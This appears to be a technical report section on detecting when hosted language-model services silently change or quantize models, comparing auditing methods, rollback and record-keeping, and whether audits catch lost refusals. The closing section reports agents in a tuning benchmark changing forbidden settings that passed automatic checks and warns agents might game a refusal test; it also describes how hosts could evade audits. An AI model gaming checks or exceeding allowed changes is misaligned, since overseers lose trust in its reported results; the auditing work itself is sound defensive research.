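The simplest check is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Moonshot's test suite for outside hosts has six parts, none of which tests refusals. One part is competition mathematics with long answers, which can expose KV cache bugs and damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Benchmark scores detect drift poorly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), quantized models scored so close to the originals that an auditor with a limited budget could easily miss the substitution. *Token Arena* (2026) instead sends 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature 0 and measures the KL divergence between each host's probabilities and those of the developer's own service, averaged over both directions. Hosts that openly label a model as quantized don't lose points for it.

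### Tracking the first token

Log probabilities contain more information than text, so a test that uses them needs very few tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with the log probabilities of the top candidates. They repeat this, average each candidate's log probability, and compare the averages from two periods. To check whether the difference could be noise, they shuffle the samples between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large.

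They monitored 189 services hourly for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. None of the hosts they contacted confirmed a change. They flagged no changes in 19 OpenAI services, including a GPT-4o version for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The two studies covered different periods and the alarm threshold was high, but the contrast suggests that many new fingerprints reflect changes with little effect on output.

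*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model using only its text output. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. The method looks for prompts where the top two tokens are so nearly tied that the service gives different answers at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears.

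If two tokens are equally likely and the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, which would be a false alarm. With ten samples, this happens only 0.2% of the time. The researchers use three samples on each of five prompts and average the results. In 23 days of monitoring, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One of these was a switch to an entirely different model, which the host confirmed in its public changelog.

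### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

A service that has used a 4-bit copy from the start won't show any change over time, so an auditor needs a reference to detect the copy. *Model equality testing* collects replies from the service and from the original weights, then checks whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt.

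*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the service among many replies from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a text-only audit detected 4-bit serving of a 4-billion-parameter model with every kind of prompt tried, but for smaller models detection depended on the prompt.

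In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited a DeepSeek model on six outside hosts. They requested one token many times in each of 12 contexts, grouped the answers into categories, and estimated the KL divergence from DeepSeek's own service. All six hosts differed significantly, with divergences between 0.12 and 0.57, while a repeat test of DeepSeek's service gave approximately zero. The host with the smallest divergence openly used an 8-bit format, so a large divergence doesn't show that a host has compressed the model.

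An average can hide an intermittent fault, so Wu, Ying and colleagues also collected 20 texts of 500 tokens from each host and looked at the worst ones. One host had the smallest typical deviation, but its worst run deviated 42% more than the worst run from DeepSeek itself. This is a reason to keep checking that host, but 20 runs are too few to prove it has an intermittent fault.

### Verification that tolerates rounding

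An auditor who has the weights can check a reply token by token, but can't expect exact agreement unless both sides use the same deterministic kernels on the same hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) instead measures how far each token is from the one the auditor would have chosen.

Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, they can reproduce those random numbers. They feed the finished reply through the trusted model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again, and compute for each position

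$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t}+T g_{t})$$

where $\ell$ are the auditor's logits, $g$ the random numbers, $T$ the temperature, $t$ the token that the host sent and $\hat t$ the auditor's own choice. If the tokens agree, $\delta$ is zero. If the auditor's totals are 12.4 for "No" and 12.3 for "Yes" and the host sent "Yes", $\delta$ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A $\delta$ of 5 would need another explanation.

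Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The auditor averages $\delta$ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than the hardware produces in honest runs. What counts as honest is partly a choice, because switching a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to another inference program caused deviations about as large as an 8-bit KV cache did.

The seed also makes cheating harder. A host could hide quantization from a test of average likelihood by adjusting the temperature, but the seeded test still detected it. At temperature 0 the test needs no seed, so anyone with the weights can run it today, although a host could evade it by serving the proper model only at temperature 0.

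Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way in November 2025. Two matched their advertised precision. The other three deviated more, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference.

Speculative decoding complicates the seeded test because, even with strict verification, the program may use its random numbers differently and so produce another valid text. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this case, but they propose that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or a bonus token.

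If the host cooperates, it can also send a compressed fingerprint of its activations. This check needs far fewer tokens, but it only shows that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees but are too slow to be practical. One system takes about 13 minutes to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, or roughly 18 days for a 2,000-token reply.

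The table compares the main methods. *AUC* is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two AUC figures come from models altered by fine-tuning, pruning or noise, not quantization.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Sensitivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token log probabilities (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues) | Log probabilities from the service | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, tested hourly |
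| Nearly tied prompts (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues) | Text | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year, tested hourly |
| Model equality testing | Text and reference samples | Median power 77.4% | 200–250 requests per test |
| Rank test | Text and the weights | Misses 8-bit copies | 100 requests and 10,000 reference replies |
| Seeded replay (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, and the seed above temperature 0 | 4-bit weights in about 300 tokens, 8-bit KV cache typically in 1,000–5,000 | One pass over each reply |
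| Activation fingerprints (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights and the host's cooperation | 4-bit weights in 2 tokens | Up to a few bytes per token in most tests |

### Would an audit notice a lost refusal?

These tests can detect quantization even when they can't measure its effect on safety, because rounding the weights affects thousands of ordinary tokens as well as a few refusals. The lab can then compare refusals directly.

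An audit may not detect the lost refusal. In the earlier quantization example, "I" led "Sure" by 0.2 in logits before rounding reversed the order. At temperature 0, an auditor with the original weights would record a $\delta$ of 0.2 for "Sure". Honest runs of the Llama model exceeded 0.12 on about one token in a thousand, so a single token at 0.2 would look like ordinary rounding error. The rest of the harmful reply may match the auditor's output exactly, since the auditor's model also continues from the compliant opening.

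Changes that appear mainly on unusual input, such as long sessions or jailbreaks, are the hardest to catch. Suppose an optimization makes a model comply with one more of every 100 harmful requests, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Only one reply in 100,000 changes. An auditor would need to sample about 300,000 replies from ordinary traffic for a 95% chance of including a changed one, but only about 300 replies to harmful requests.

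A lab should send some of its safety prompts through the live product, including in long sessions and sessions resumed after a break. It could also look among them for prompts where the model gives nearly equal probability to two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If those probabilities later move apart, something has changed near the decision to refuse, though one prompt can't show whether the model has become less safe overall.

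Outside hosts may recognize test prompts and send them to a better model. A lab that audits its own servers can get similarly misleading results by accident if its test traffic goes to separate machines or a different build.

### Gradual release, rollback and records

In a gradual release, the operator sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new configuration, waits, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from crashes and garbled text, but it measures refusals slowly. If the system receives a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% release receives ten harmful requests a day. Collecting the 2,900 prompts needed for the non-inferiority test in the earlier example would take 290 days. The lab should send its test prompts directly to the new servers.

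The operator should also decide in advance what triggers a return to the old configuration. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about one, if the errors are independent, but could miss an intermittent fault. A sensible compromise is to run a larger test after a single alarm and roll back automatically only if that test fails or the output is plainly broken. The operator must keep the old weights and software ready to run and, when rolling back, clear any cached text that the new configuration processed.

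None of this works if nobody can say what was running. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. Every logged reply should carry an identifier for a stored record that includes:

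- cryptographic hashes of the weights, any adapter and any draft model
- the inference software, attention kernels and type of processor
- number formats for weights, activations and KV cache
- rules for cache eviction, sparse attention and accepting drafted tokens
- the system prompt, prompt template and default sampling settings

Outsiders have to trust such a record unless the hardware authenticates it. With *attestation*, the model runs in a protected part of the processor, which signs each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and software. The signature would prove which configuration produced the reply, but not that the configuration was safe. Ristea and Mavroudis note that commercial services would need new hardware support and key management to offer attestation.

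### AI agents that tune inference software

Configurations may soon change more often, because AI agents can now do much of the tuning. In *RSIBench-Infra*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents up to eight hours to speed up existing programs for running or training models. The 20 tasks included language models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Of 130 scored attempts, 86 made the program more than 10% faster. The agents changed caching or memory use in 39 attempts and speculative decoding in 23. The agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 3 hours and 36 minutes on average.

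Agents in the benchmark sometimes changed settings they shouldn't have. One altered the repetition penalty of a speech model, and the result passed the automatic quality test, but Wu, Wang and colleagues rejected it for breaking the rules. The benchmark doesn't show how readily agents would quantize a model to gain speed, because the rules required them to keep the supplied number format for the weights.

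Those quality tests are small, and none covers refusals. For most of the text models, the agent's version had to reach a set accuracy on 100 questions about long documents, which is too few to reveal a small loss. A lab that uses such agents could add a refusal test to the conditions for accepting a change. It should hide some of the prompts from the agent, since an agent that can run the test repeatedly may find a change that passes without preserving refusals on other prompts.
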